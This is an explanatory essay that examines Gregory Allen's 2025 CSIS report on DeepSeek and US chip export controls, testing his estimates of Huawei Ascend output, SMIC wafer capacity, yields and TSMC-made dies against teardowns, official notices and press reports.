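# Gregory Allen's 2025 CSIS report on DeepSeek, Huawei's AI chips and export controls

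## The report's question, argument and forecasts

On 7 March 2025 Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington, published *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Allen asked whether US export controls on AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, could still slow China's progress in AI after a Chinese laboratory, DeepSeek, had built models close to the best American ones. He answered that the controls could slow it but not stop it, and only if the United States prevented large-scale chip smuggling and kept the chip designer Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC from offering a workable Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips.

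Allen then directed the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS. He had joined in April 2022 from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he ran strategy and policy (CSIS 2022). A speaker's biography from SEMICON Taiwan, a trade event, quotes *The Economist* placing his earlier CSIS reports "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy". He had also criticised how Washington carried out that policy, and much of the March report makes similar criticisms. He left CSIS in 2026 and now heads his own firm, Decision Tree Research.

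DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week, its app topped Apple's US chart of free downloads, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day. On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that rules meant to impede Chinese AI "may actually be accelerating it". Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but he rejected the further claim that DeepSeek had removed the need for large numbers of advanced chips.

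### Making an AI chip

Nvidia designs its AI chips and pays TSMC of Taiwan to make them. Huawei designs its Ascend AI chips, and SMIC makes them in Shanghai. Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. Machines build circuits on its surface by repeating a few steps many times. Lithography projects a pattern with light, etching removes material along the pattern, and deposition adds new layers. In *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff calls these steps front-end fabrication, to distinguish them from the assembly, packaging and testing that follow.

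The industry names each generation of chipmaking process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. When Allen wrote, SMIC was making 7 nm chips in volume. Going much further requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Export controls have kept all of them out of China, so SMIC uses an older type.

The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, single pieces of silicon. A logic die does the computing. Yield is the share of dies that work as intended, and it depends heavily on die size, because defects land at random and a larger die is more likely to contain one. For comparison, Allen cites TSMC's own 7 nm process, in which roughly 41.5 percent of Nvidia's large AI dies were free of defects in 2020, against more than 90 percent of Apple's much smaller phone processors. Designers therefore build in spare parts and electrical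 fuses that can switch off a damaged region so the rest of the die remains usable.

A logic die also needs a fast supply of data. Most leading AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the logic die. Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one unit, and some units fail at that step too. A country that wants to make its own AI chips has to master all of these steps, and an export control on any one of them can delay the rest.

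### The controls up to January 2025

Huawei faced the controls first. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut it off from TSMC by tightening its restrictions under the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced licence requirements for advanced computing chips and for goods going to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or the more advanced kinds of memory. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. The restriction on computing chips applied only to those that exceeded two thresholds, one for total processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which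 a chip exchanges data with other chips.

BIS revised the thresholds on 17 October 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The revision added a measure of performance density, which is processing power relative to die area. Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that this was a response to a workaround in the earlier rules.

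On 2 December 2024, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. Allen was scathing about the timing. Bloomberg had reported in August that HBM would be restricted, which left Huawei months to buy it.

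The last piece, the Foundry Rule of 15 January 2025, dealt with chips that TSMC and other contract manufacturers make for customers who may be fronts. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) lists three ways to overcome this presumption. An approved or authorised designer can attest that the chip falls below the performance threshold, the manufacturer can package the chip outside China and other restricted destinations and verify its transistor count, or an approved packaging company can verify the count. The rule came too late to stop Huawei from obtaining TSMC dies through shell companies. Allen had new information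 about this from unnamed officials.

### The H800 and DeepSeek's success

Allen traced DeepSeek's success in large part to the double threshold in the October 2022 export controls, which restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed. Government sources told him that officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the limits. Officials had not anticipated that Nvidia could blow fuses on its A100 chips to bring the interconnect speed below the threshold without reducing processing power. Nvidia sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, took some re-engineering but was also legal to sell.

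Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including chips with little use in AI.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 builds, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Allen accepted this account largely because of the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's innovations are what an engineer would devise for chips with a slow interconnect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supports Thompson's argument by describing a training schedule that overlaps most of the communication between chips with computation. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, draws the same inference as Allen. DeepSeek got its H800s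 before the stricter controls of October 2023, so those controls may not yet have had time to work.

DeepSeek also had access to chips other than the H800. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any rule forbade it. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, said the two companies also had 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. The loophole explains how DeepSeek could train V3, but it explains less of the company's earlier research.

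DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.576 million, is for training V3 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour). DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which 2.664 million went to the main training run, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 to post-training, the tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. DeepSeek's paper states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and Allen rightly faulted readers who took it for the cost of developing the model. He was slightly wrong to write that it excluded post-training, which accounts for only $10,000 of the total. Many outlets, including World Economic Forum (2025), also misattributed the V3 figure to R1.

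Even so, V3 took relatively little compute to train. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compare its 2.788 million GPU hours with the 30.84 million used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama took about eleven times as many hours, on better chips, for comparable or worse results. They warn that differences in hardware and other techniques complicate the comparison.

Allen cited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as evidence that the controls hurt. Liang had told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had also put the handicap at two to four times the computing power for the same result. This is good evidence of a shortage, because Liang was the person best placed to know about it and was speaking after the H800 ban. Allen's other evidence, that DeepSeek suffered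 outages and suspended new sign-ups after R1's release, is weaker. The company blamed cyberattacks. Allen thought a lack of chips "far more likely", which is plausible but is his inference.

The rest of Allen's argument concerns the future. DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could apply them to far larger stocks of chips. He also did not expect efficiency to reduce demand. After R1, the four largest US data-centre buyers announced spending for 2025 nearly 50 percent above the record of 2024. He expected Nvidia to move to newer processes while SMIC, without EUV, probably stayed near 7 nm. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which first appeared in The Wire China, reports that Huawei's Ascend 910B improved on its predecessor by a factor of only 1.2, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. On this view, most of the controls' effect was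 still to come, and smuggling or a Chinese supply of chips could undermine it. Allen was not confident about enforcement. Reporters had found eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million, and BIS had fewer than 600 employees to police all US exports with both civilian and military uses.

### Zhang's objection

The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) had argued that the restrictions had "the opposite effect" to the one intended. Allen quotes a fuller version of the argument, in which China's gains in efficiency are a direct response to the restrictions. On this view, engineers who are denied chips learn to do more with fewer. Allen calls this "in one sense true" but gives three reasons for thinking it deeply flawed.

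Allen argued that it is strange to say export controls caused firms to pursue efficiency, because everyone was already pursuing it. The research institute Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms and model designs were yielding a threefold improvement every year, and V3 fitted that trend. High-Flyer was obsessive about fast computing before there were any chip controls, since a trading firm can profit from being nanoseconds faster.

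That refutes the idea that scarcity created the search for efficiency. But Zhang's argument depends only on the weaker claim that scarcity made Chinese engineers search harder or in more productive directions. Allen partly concedes this when he writes that DeepSeek favoured techniques suited to the H800's limitations.

Sanderson and colleagues tried to measure how far such techniques can carry a laboratory that is short of chips. They define the gain from a technique as *C*<sub>b</sub>/*C*<sub>e</sub>, the computing the old method needs divided by the computing the new one needs for equal performance. In small test models, techniques that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Others made small models worse and matched the old methods only as the models grew. The researchers place the mixture-of-experts design in this second group. That design, central to V3, activates only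 part of the model for each piece of text. The test models were far smaller than V3. If the pattern holds at full size, a laboratory under controls could keep improving but would struggle to benefit from methods that work better at larger scale. That would weaken both Zhang's argument and the expectation that the controls will halt progress.

Allen next replied that the objection leaves out how much further along China might be without the controls. He noted that before 2022, Chinese firms were producing more AI patents than American firms and nearly as many highly cited papers, and were spending nearly as much on data centres. It was therefore "entirely possible" that an unrestricted China would already be ahead.

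Nobody can observe how China would have done without the export controls. The figures show that it had the means to compete, but not that it would have won, and Liang's complaint establishes a shortage of chips without saying what DeepSeek would have built with more. Zhang's argument has the same weakness, because saying that the controls spurred innovation means that there would have been less of it if Nvidia had kept selling. The reply succeeds as a rebuttal because it shows that a good Chinese model under controls doesn't prove that the controls backfired, but it is weak evidence that they worked.

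Allen's last point was that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so a chip denied to China went to another customer, most likely an American one. This is the most concrete of the three replies, and it holds as long as the shortage lasts. But although the controls sent the best chips to American buyers, a large part of the supply still went to China. The A800 and H800 were still going there through most of 2023. By Allen's figures, Nvidia then reportedly shipped a million H20s, a weaker chip aimed at the Chinese market, to China in 2024, and took $17 billion from Chinese customers in its latest fiscal year.

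### Delay, and what it is worth

Another objection is that the controls have some effect but probably not enough. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI wrote in the *Fletcher Security Review* that the controls had "only delayed, not stopped" Chinese innovation in the AI supply chain, and that Washington would therefore have to reassess its strategy. RUSI's notice of 14 May 2025, *Deepseek*, gives this as the thesis of Hurel's article, *DeepSeek*.

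Allen and Hurel largely agree on the facts. Allen had written two months earlier that export controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Hurel counts this as a shortcoming, but for Allen delay is the purpose. He wanted to give American firms time to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, and to turn that victory into more durable advantages. Whether a delay of a year or two justifies lost sales and a more determined competitor therefore depends on whether a short lead at the right moment can become a long one. Allen assumed that it might but wrote little about how.

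### Allen before Congress

Allen submitted the report to the House Science Committee on 8 April 2025, attached to his written statement, *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025). The statement repeats the report's account of the H800 and its forecast for SMIC. Allen added that press coverage of DeepSeek had been out of proportion to its technical achievement, and judged its January models to be on par with the best American models of the previous summer.

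Allen made a stronger counterfactual claim when he appeared before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he thought it "possible, perhaps even likely" that without the controls the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China. He offered no new way of testing this, but he gave a better answer to the charge that controls encourage self-reliance. He pointed to solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States imposed no export controls and Chinese firms came to dominate or threatened to. The comparison shows that China does not need controls to spur it on, but not that controls never do so. Allen admitted that they had increased the desire in Beijing and in Chinese companies for home-made equipment, but denied that desire alone produces it.

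Allen advised the senators to stop trying to change China's goals and instead make them "as expensive and complicated as possible" (Allen, 2025, official text). That same month, President Trump decided to approve export licences for certain advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) later defended his decision.

### The forecasts

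Five statements in the March 2025 report are definite enough to check against later evidence:

- China "will have millions of chips within the next year or two", meaning Huawei's Ascends. The outer limit is March 2027.
- SMIC expects to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. This was the company's target as unnamed sources relayed it to Allen, and it covers phone and other chips as well as Ascends.
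- Huawei and DeepSeek have "a credible path" to a cluster of a million Ascend chips, "should they seek to build one". The condition makes this hard to refute, since a path may exist that nobody takes.
- CANN, Huawei's platform for programming its chips, will need years to become a viable alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent. Industry sources told Allen that DeepSeek had reached the same view after trying it.
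- The United States cannot realistically expect a lead in AI of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls. This sets a ceiling on the lead and does not predict its size.

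## What unnamed sources told CSIS, and the arithmetic built on it

Allen's forecast of millions of Ascends and his claim about a million-chip cluster rest on two short calculations. One starts from the logic dies that Huawei already had from TSMC, and the other from the wafers that SMIC could process. The inputs are harder to check than the multiplication, because most came from people Allen did not name.

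| Input | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| TSMC made more than 2 million 910B logic dies, all now with Huawei | Government officials |
| About 75 percent of 910Cs survive advanced packaging | Industry sources |
| Huawei has enough HBM for at least a year of its expected production | Industry sources |
| About 20 percent of SMIC's Ascend dies work fully | "A source", later backed by industry sources |
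| SMIC makes 20,000 7 nm wafers a month | Nobody named or described |
| SMIC is aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025 | "Sources" |

The 20,000 figure appears only in a heading of the CSIS report. It is consistent with an earlier CSIS analysis, *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, which in December 2024 put SMIC's 7 nm output in the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month. But the same people may have provided information for both.

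Readers can guess what a source had access to from labels such as "government officials". An official who enforces export controls might have seen records of TSMC's shipments, and someone at an equipment maker might know where its machines are. But the labels do not show how many people supplied a figure, whether one person supplied several figures, or whether anyone had seen a document. Such testimony can show that someone apparently well placed believed something on a given date, often in enough detail for later evidence to confirm or refute it, but it cannot provide a margin of error. Allen himself added "if true" after the die count.

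### The dies from TSMC

A Taiwanese official, also unnamed, had told the *New York Times* that the chips TSMC made for Huawei's shell companies "ended up in the hands of Huawei". That supports what the officials told CSIS about where the chips went, but not about how many there were.

Each 910C uses two of these dies, so 2 million dies make at most 1 million 910Cs. If a quarter of those chips fail in packaging, 750,000 are left, and each failure wastes two good dies and the memory. Allen gave both the 1 million figure and the 75 percent packaging yield but did not multiply them. He used the full 1 million when discussing the million-chip cluster, though he also expected SMIC to add to that number.

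The total of 750,000 assumes that every die goes into a 910C. The 910B needs only one die, and if Huawei had put 500,000 into 910Bs, the remaining 1.5 million would have made about 560,000 finished 910Cs. The total also assumes that the officials were counting only working dies. Allen wrote that TSMC "manufactured" more than 2 million, which could include defective ones. If only 41.5 percent were free of defects, the rate he cites for Nvidia's dies at TSMC in 2020, they would be enough for about 415,000 910Cs, before any packaging losses.

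Allen's figure of "more than 2 million" dies is a minimum. A month later, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million (Taipei Times, 2025). He was counting chips that matched a design ordered by the Chinese firm Sophgo and that had probably reached Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, gave more than 2.9 million. That many dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs, or nearly 1.1 million after packaging losses. Heim put his name and reputation behind his estimate, while Allen's officials were anonymous. But Heim had also commented on a draft of Allen's report, so his count and Allen's may not be fully independent.

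Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argued that TSMC had made the die for the original Ascend 910, an older design, and had no role in the 910B or 910C. It also said that the 910C contained one compute die, not two. If so, Huawei had a large stock of the wrong dies for the 910C, and Allen's first calculation would fail. Later evidence favours Allen on both points. Epoch AI describes the 910C as having two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and cites a teardown that found TSMC's dies inside it.

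### The memory to go with them

Huawei also needed HBM for a million chips, and Allen thought it probably had enough. He thought so partly because Huawei had months to buy HBM legally between the leak of the planned ban and the ban itself, and partly because the industry sources said it had a stockpile, mostly from Samsung and possibly bought through shell companies.

Reuters' *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024), published on 6 August, supports the account of the buying. It cited three unnamed sources who said that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. They had been buying more since early that year, before the leak. One source said that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, and one said that Huawei was using a version called HBM2E in its Ascend chip. The December rule stopped sales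 of HBM2E and all later versions to China, but still allowed some sales of the older HBM2.

It also had slightly more time after the 2 December announcement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) did not require exporters to comply with its HBM controls until 31 December.

All this makes a large stockpile believable but doesn't establish its size. Reuters noted that the volume was hard to estimate. Allen's sources measured the stock in months of Huawei's planned production, but he did not report how many chips Huawei planned to make. If it planned to make 300,000 in a year, a year's supply of memory would be far too little for a million chips. There was no figure in physical units until Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for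 1.6 million 910Cs.

### From a wafer to a finished chip

The second calculation concerns the dies that SMIC could make itself, and it begins with geometry. The 910B's logic die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, according to Tom's Hardware, which gives the area of 665.61 mm² that Allen used. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,686 mm². Dividing one by the other gives 106 dies, but rectangles do not fill a circle, and a die that runs over the edge is useless. The standard approximation subtracts a correction for the edge, where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* the area of a die:

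dies per wafer ≈ π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*) = 106.2 − 25.8 ≈ 80

Allen's "roughly 80" is therefore right. At a 20 percent yield, 16 of the 80 dies work fully. They make eight 910Cs, six of which survive packaging.

Six finished chips per wafer is very few, which made the TSMC dies valuable to Huawei. At SMIC's die yield, Huawei would have needed 125,000 wafers to get 2 million fully working dies. At 20,000 wafers a month, that is more than six months of SMIC's entire 7 nm output, leaving no capacity for phone chips.

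### The tools SMIC lacked

Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC was held back by a lack of American equipment for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology (measuring a chip's features during manufacture), not by lithography. Before Dutch export controls took effect in mid-2023, SMIC had bought enough of ASML's older lithography machines to process 85,000 wafers a month across two plants: SN1, which mainly makes 14 nm chips, and SN2, the only plant in China with a working 7 nm line. The shortage of inspection and metrology tools also kept yield low, and low output gave SMIC's engineers less of the experience they needed to improve yield.

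According to the sources, three other Chinese factories had the equipment SMIC needed: SiEn's, Pensun's and Huawei's own plant in Dongguan. All three had acquired it legally, because US rules restricted these tools only for certain users and uses. SiEn and Pensun had told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and had denied any affiliation with Huawei. DIGITIMES Asia's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) later listed Pensun as a Huawei shadow fab.

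SiEn and Pensun had too few customers to keep all their tools busy, and some of the tools had never gone into production, so the companies were willing to sell. The parties negotiated a sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. Allen's sources were "under the impression" that all the equipment SMIC wanted was by then either installed at SN2 or on site awaiting installation.

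That phrase suggests that the sources had not checked the factory floor. Allen gives no number of machines and no price, so he explains how SMIC could expand but not by how much. For support, he turns to Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chips. Allen thinks Ren might have meant the transfer, but Ren could equally have meant several other things.

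The target of 50,000 wafers a month also exceeds what SMIC's public statements imply for SN2. SMIC had given the two plants a combined maximum of 85,000 and planned to split production evenly, which leaves about 42,500 for SN2. Allen noticed the discrepancy but did not know whether SMIC would make some 7 nm chips at SN1 or had found a way to increase SN2's output.

### What 50,000 wafers would make

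Allen calculated how many Ascend chips SMIC could produce if it reached the target and made nothing else. The same calculation for 20,000 wafers gives SMIC's potential output at its starting capacity.

| | 20,000 wafers a month | 50,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Dies a month | 1.6 million | 4 million |
| Fully working dies a month | 320,000 | 800,000 |
| 910Cs a month before packaging losses | 160,000 | 400,000 |
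| 910Cs a year before packaging losses | 1.92 million | 4.8 million |
| 910Cs a year after packaging losses | 1.44 million | 3.6 million |

The 4.8 million figure is an upper limit. Allen said SMIC was unlikely to give all its 7 nm capacity to Ascend chips, because Huawei also needed it for phones, laptops, data centres and telecoms equipment, and SMIC had other customers. He also did not know how much HBM Huawei had. At the ratio Patel and colleagues used, about eight HBM stacks per chip, 4.8 million 910Cs would need about 38 million stacks.

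Nobody told Allen what share of the wafers would go to Ascends, though his forecast depends on that share as much as on anything his sources did tell him. To finish a million 910Cs a year, SMIC would have to set aside about 14,000 wafers a month. That is 70 percent of its output at 20,000 wafers a month, which would have severely damaged Huawei's phone business, but only 28 percent at 50,000. The tool transfer therefore matters a great deal to the forecast, because with it Huawei could plausibly make that many 910Cs and still sell phones.

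### Twenty percent or forty

Yield matters just as much, since doubling it doubles the number of working chips from each wafer, and the unnamed sources disagreed about it. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) says that Reuters' sources put the 910C's yield at about 20 percent in November 2024, while the 910B reportedly had a yield of 50 percent. On 24 February 2025, the *Financial Times* cited two people with knowledge of the matter, in a passage quoted by Wccftech, as saying that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to "close to 40 per cent", from 20 percent about a year before. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) adds from the same report that the improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

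Industry sources told CSIS that this was wrong and that the yield was still 20 percent. Both sets of sources are anonymous, and counting them doesn't settle the disagreement. Allen suggested that the newspaper's sources might have included dies that work but with degraded performance. This is plausible, because the *Financial Times* defined yield as the percentage of "functional" chips, whereas Allen's 20 percent counts only dies with no defect that affects performance. Both figures could therefore be correct. The same ambiguity might explain how the 910B could have a yield of 50 percent and the 910C a yield of 20 percent when they use the same die.

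But if Allen is right about this, his figure may be the less useful of the two for counting chips. He excluded the degraded dies because he understood that Huawei's customers had little interest in them. Tom's Hardware, however, wrote that most 910Bs and 910Cs ship with some of their computing elements disabled. If Huawei can sell such chips, a wafer produces more than six, or twelve at a usable yield of 40 percent, though some would be slower.

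Allen's report also contains a figure that allows a rough physical check. He put SMIC's yield on processors for Huawei's Mate phones at 50 to 70 percent, without saying who told him. If defects land at random, the yield *Y* of a die of area *A* depends on the density of defects *D*:

*Y* = e<sup>−*AD*</sup>

Two dies made on the same process should have roughly the same *D*, so the larger die's yield is the smaller die's yield raised to the power of the larger area divided by the smaller. Notebookcheck lists the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor announced in November 2024, at 136.6 mm². In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured its successor at about 140 mm² and found the two nearly identical in area. The Ascend die is about 4.9 times as large as the Kirin 9020.

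| Yield on the phone chip | Implied yield on the Ascend die |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent |
| 60 percent | 8 percent |
| 70 percent | 18 percent |
| 83 percent | 40 percent |

An Ascend yield of 20 percent therefore fits only the top of Allen's range for phone chips. In the middle of the range, SMIC would get about six good Ascend dies per wafer rather than 16. A yield of 40 percent, if it counted only flawless dies, would require a phone-chip yield well above the range. This supports Allen's reading of the *Financial Times* figure only if the range is sound, and the range is no better sourced than the other figures.

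The formula also tends to underestimate yields for large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact than random scatter would, and some phone chips fail for reasons unrelated to defects, such as running too slowly. Either effect would put the true Ascend yield above the table's figure, so 20 percent is possible even if the yield of SMIC's phone chips was somewhat below 70 percent.

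Huawei's later designs suggest that yield on the large die remained a problem. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950, which succeeds the 910C, uses two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C used two of 665 mm². Epoch thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. At the defect density that gives a 70 percent yield on a phone chip, the smaller size alone would raise the yield per die from 18 percent to 35 percent.

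## Teardowns and official records on where the dies and tools came from

Allen's calculations depend on TSMC having made dies for Huawei and SMIC having acquired the tools it lacked. Evidence on both has since come from sources other than his, and it is much better for the dies than for the tools.

### What the teardowns found

TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, takes chips apart to find out who made them and how. Analysts typically remove the packaging with heat or acid, photograph the die, then cut through it and examine the cross-section under an electron microscope. They can measure features that depend on the factory's process, such as the spacing of transistors and wires and the materials in each layer. Dimensions differ between factories even for chips of the same nominal generation, so analysts can compare an unknown die with dies whose maker they know.

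In October 2024 TechInsights found that TSMC had made the processor in an Ascend 910B. *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and that Huawei told Bloomberg the 910B did not exist. Tom's Hardware doubted the innocent explanation that Huawei was using up processors it had bought before the ban, because it found it hard to believe that Huawei had enough of them to sell more than half a million in 2024 alone.

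TechInsights next examined the 910C and announced on 25 August that it had finished its initial analyses (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg reported the results in October. According to Notebookcheck's summary, *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, the logic came from TSMC and the older-generation HBM came from Samsung and SK Hynix.

TSMC replied to the finding that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die", and that it had since stopped making and selling the chips. TSMC did not dispute that it had made the die. Its reply implies that production continued until about October 2024, four years after it says it stopped supplying Huawei, which makes old stock a poor explanation.

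The memory is consistent with what industry sources told Allen about a stockpile bought mostly from Samsung. Notebookcheck, drawing partly on SemiAnalysis, says Huawei has also been evading the ban by removing HBM from products packaged loosely for that purpose. A teardown cannot show when Huawei bought the memory or which of these routes it came through.

A teardown also cannot show how many TSMC dies Huawei has. TechInsights did not say in its announcement how many samples it examined, and Notebookcheck describes a single chip. If analysts opened three 910Cs chosen at random, they would find TSMC dies in all three about one time in twenty even if SMIC had supplied the dies for 63 percent of all 910Cs. With ten chips, the equivalent SMIC share is 26 percent. Real samples are not random either, because a teardown firm takes what it can get, and several chips may come from one batch. Even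 a precise estimate of TSMC's share would not give the number of TSMC dies.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, drew a broader conclusion from the finding. He wrote to the commerce secretary that the evidence suggested the 910C "was not made in China", and he doubted that China could make it at scale "or even at all" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The teardown shows that some 910Cs contain imported dies, but it does not rule out that SMIC made others.

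### Sophgo

Allen's report mentions only "shell companies", but journalists had already named one company, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. In a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2025), two unnamed people said a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. According to TechSpot, the sources said that after sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, it gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them on to TSMC.

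Tom's Hardware had dismissed such a scheme as impossible, arguing that TSMC would never believe an intermediary had designed so complex a chip. The objection was reasonable, so it is fair to ask how carefully TSMC looked. TSMC says in its defence that a contract manufacturer sees little of what happens to a chip after delivery. In its annual report for 2025, it added that export controls often depend on a chip's features or performance, which manufacturers may be unable to verify.

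Accounts differ on how TSMC responded in October 2024. Fortune (2024) carried a statement from the company on 18 October, after a report that the Commerce Department was investigating its work with Huawei. A few days later, Tom's Hardware wrote that TSMC had indicated that it uncovered an attempt by Huawei to order the 910B through a proxy and refused the work. If so, TSMC did not refuse all such work, since TechInsights found the die in a finished product. TSMC also said that it had "proactively communicated" with the Commerce Department, but Reuters reported that the company notified Washington only after TechInsights published its finding.

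The Taipei Times reports that TSMC halted shipments to the client around the time of the TechInsights finding. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), another copy of the Reuters report, names the client as Sophgo. It adds that in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were made at 7 nm or more advanced nodes and could be used for AI. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC disclosed that it had notified the American and Taiwanese authorities in October that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". The report does not name the customer.

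Sophgo denied in October 2024 ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The denial does not explain how a die matching Sophgo's order got into Huawei's processor.

The US government put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), effective on 16 January, added 14 companies in China and two in Singapore. Eight of them use the name Sophgo or Sophon, as their main name or as an alias. Supplying the listed companies with anything subject to US export rules, including some foreign-made goods, requires a licence, which the bureau presumes it will refuse. The bureau's reasons were that the companies had helped to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, that they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and that they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei".

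The notice's wording is weaker than that of the press reports. It cites a risk of diversion but includes no finding that Sophgo had already diverted anything, and it gives no number of dies. The legal test requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is involved in, or might become involved in, activities against US interests. Still, the official notice named Huawei alongside Sophgo seven weeks before Allen's report.

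Members of Congress have since been blunter. An April 2026 report from the House Select Committee on China stated as fact that Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. The committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) quotes an August letter in which the chairman called Sophgo a "front company" and said Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies through it in 2023 and 2024. A 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee refers more cautiously to "potentially millions".

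These statements from Congress repeat outside estimates and do not add an official count. Moolenaar's letter cites SemiAnalysis for the claim. The April report's figure of nearly three million matches an estimate by Lennart Heim of RAND that many outlets had carried a year earlier, including heise in *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

### The investigation of TSMC

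Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC "could face" a penalty of $1 billion or more. Some later accounts treated the penalty as already imposed. Notebookcheck wrote in October 2025 that TSMC "got fined $1 billion". In a December 2025 letter, Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but the footnote cites only the April report of a possible fine.

The evidence suggests that TSMC had received no such fine by early 2026. On 11 February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) called this the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history. The highest was the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for supplying Huawei. If TSMC had been fined $1 billion, the Applied Materials penalty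 would have ranked third. TSMC's annual report for 2025, which covers some events as late as March 2026, says the company has been cooperating with the authorities' requests since October 2024 and mentions no penalty in its account of the matter. In April 2026 the House committee still called the $1 billion penalty "potential".

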